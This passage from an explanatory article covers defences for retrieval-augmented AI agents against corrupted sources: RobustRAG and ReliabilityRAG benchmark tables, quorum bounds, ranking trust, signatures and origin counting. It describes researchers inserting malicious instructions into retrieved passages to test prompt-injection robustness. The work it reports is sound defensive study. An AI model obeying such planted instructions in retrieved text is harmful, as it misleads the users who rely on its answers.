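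The table gives their results for Mistral-7B with ten passages, one of which an attacker controls. The guaranteed figure holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a score out of 100.

| Task | Without an attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 81 | 71 |
| Short answers, recent news | 71 | 38 |
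| Short answers, general questions | 61 | 26 |
| Short biographies | 64.8 | 46.6 |

On the news questions, an ordinary system scored 69% without an attack, so the protection did not reduce accuracy there. On biographies, it lowered the score from 78.4 to 64.8. Accuracy under attack can also be well above the guaranteed minimum. When the researchers inserted malicious instructions into one passage, the protected system still answered 72% of the news questions correctly, while the ordinary system answered 5%. A more effective attack might lower the protected system's accuracy further, but not below the guaranteed 38%.

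An agent can't tell whether a new question belongs to the guaranteed 38%. Certification starts from passages that no attacker has touched and needs the correct answer for comparison, so it measures how robust the system is on a set of test questions and doesn't certify each answer.

Xiang and colleagues also state a limit that applies to every such system. If an attacker can write anything, the pages with useful information must outnumber the malicious ones, and irrelevant pages don't help. A search for an obscure bridge might return ten pages, with only two that mention its opening. Two malicious pages among the other eight would then remove any guarantee.

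#### Looking for the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, called a maximum independent set, and answers from that group. If two groups are equally large, it uses the one with higher-ranked documents.

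If the second model makes no mistakes and fewer than half the documents are corrupt, the winning group is exactly the set of honest documents. This matches the quorum bound of 2f + 1. If the model does make mistakes, the proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents. The probability of including a malicious document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, but the theorem doesn't give a figure for ten documents.

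The proof also assumes limits on how often the second model is wrong. With eight honest documents and two malicious ones, it must report false contradictions between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. Near that limit, it may miss no more than about 14% of the contradictions between honest and malicious answers. The model that Shen and colleagues used is wrong on about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. Those tests have three possible labels, so they don't measure either rate directly, but the results leave it uncertain whether the model meets the conditions. The limit on false contradictions also gets stricter as the number of documents increases, falling to 1.25% with 40 honest documents.

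The method worked well in tests against a single corrupted document. The table gives the percentage of news questions answered correctly from ten documents when the researchers inserted malicious instructions into the first or last one.

| Model | Method | No attack | First document | Tenth document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary retrieval | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 |
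| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

The cost in accuracy was therefore small. With GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG lost one point when there was no attack, while RobustRAG lost six.

The proof assumes that honest documents agree with each other, but on the web they often don't. Given the five bridge tools, the method would find two consistent groups, T1 to T3 and T4 to T5, and choose the larger one. It would answer 1932 even though T1 to T3 share one supplier. The "independent" in "maximum independent set" means only that the documents don't contradict each other, not that their errors are independent, so copies of a single false page form a consistent group.

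#### How far to trust the ranking

Three researchers worked on both systems, but the papers treat search rankings differently. The 2024 paper assumes an attacker can manipulate rankings and doesn't rely on them. The 2025 paper argues that two decades of work by search engines to resist manipulation has made the top positions harder to corrupt than the lower ones.

This matters most in the version of ReliabilityRAG for larger searches, which draws 20 small samples from 50 documents and gives each document 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The last document has only about a 2% chance of appearing in even one of them, so an attack there fails mainly because the system rarely reads that page. Shen and colleagues report that this version still did reasonably well when an attacker controlled up to 40% of the documents, but these were the lowest-ranked ones. With the weights from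 the main tests, the bottom 20 documents have less than 4% of the total weight, while the top five have 41%.

The table gives a rough estimate of how often the GEO network might exceed each system's limit in practice. The estimate assumes that each of ten retrieved pages has the same chance of coming from the network, independently of the others.

| Network's share of pages | More than one page in ten | More than two pages in ten |
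|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 7% of searches | 0.9% of searches |
| 20% | 62% of searches | 32% of searches |

The calculation counts every promotional page as an attack, although many may be accurate. It also assumes the pages are spread evenly across subjects, while a real campaign concentrates on the subjects its clients pay for. The network's pages may make up most of the results for a question about one of its clients and none of the results for a question about bridges, so their average share is a poor guide to the risk for a particular question.

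### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can establish where a document came from. The C2PA standard, for example, lets a publisher or a camera attach a signed record of who produced a file and how it was edited. If the county archive signs its scan of the programme for the bridge's opening ceremony, an agent can verify that the scan came from the archive and that nobody has changed it since.

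A signed programme can still be incorrect. The printer may have got the year wrong, or the organisers may have postponed the ceremony after the programme went to press. A signer can also lie. The person behind "Ervin B. Hoskins" could have created a key in that name and signed every article, and the signatures would have proved only that the same key holder had approved them all.

Signatures don't prevent Sybil identities either, because one party can hold many keys. An agent that counts signers needs an authority to check that each key belongs to a different person or organisation. Douceur found such an authority necessary, and the agent has to trust it to check carefully.

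Signed records would still remove several of the problems described above. If ten newspapers print one agency report and keep its signature, the agent can see that the articles share an origin and count the report once. A signed publication date on the United Airlines story would have shown that it was from 2002. Impersonating an established newspaper would also become harder. These benefits depend on publishers signing their pages and on other sites preserving the signatures. As long as most pages are unsigned, a missing signature is little reason to distrust a page.

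### Working with partial guarantees

A guarantee with a narrow limit can still be useful. A system that withstands one malicious page in ten stops a lone vandal and forces a more serious attacker to get several pages into the results. The agent can also meet some of the missing assumptions by changing what it counts and which sources it accepts.

Suppose a web search for the bridge returns ten pages, six giving 1932 and four giving 1931. The agent follows the references on each page. Five of the six pages for 1932 lead back to the company that supplies T1, T2 and T3, and the sixth gives no reference. Of the four pages for 1931, two quote the same newspaper report, one shows the archive's programme and one cites a ledger of tolls. 1932 wins six to four if the agent counts pages, but 1931 wins three to one if it counts origins, or three to two if the page without a reference has a separate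 origin.

To be cautious, the agent can count pages it can't trace as separate origins when they oppose the leading answer and ignore them when they support it. An attacker who adds unreferenced pages can then make the agent abstain but can't make it accept a false year. Invented references remain a danger, so the agent should open the documents that pages cite.

The agent can state the condition under which the result holds without knowing f. If the date 1931 has three origins, all three must be wrong for it to be false. A reader who knows that the newspaper took its date from the printed programme can then reduce the number of origins to two.

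For questions that matter more, the operator can replace the open web with a closed list of sources, such as national heritage registers, public archives and the bridge authorities. Attackers can't add themselves to such a list, so n is fixed again, and the operator can check who runs each source before choosing f. The bounds from Byzantine fault tolerance then apply as they do to the five tools. The operator has to maintain the list, though, because organisations merge, change suppliers and sell their websites. Douceur similarly warns that when a system relies on an authority without stating it, an apparently unrelated change can remove the protection.

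The main objection to closed lists is that they leave out good sources. A local history society may hold the only diary that describes the opening, and no national register will mention it. The agent can avoid much of this loss by using the open web to find evidence and the closed list to decide between claims. A page by an unknown author gets no vote, but if it shows a photograph with an archive reference number, the agent can ask the archive for the original.

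If the origins still conflict, the agent can report the disagreement, as it did for the guidebook, and link to each origin so the reader can continue the search.
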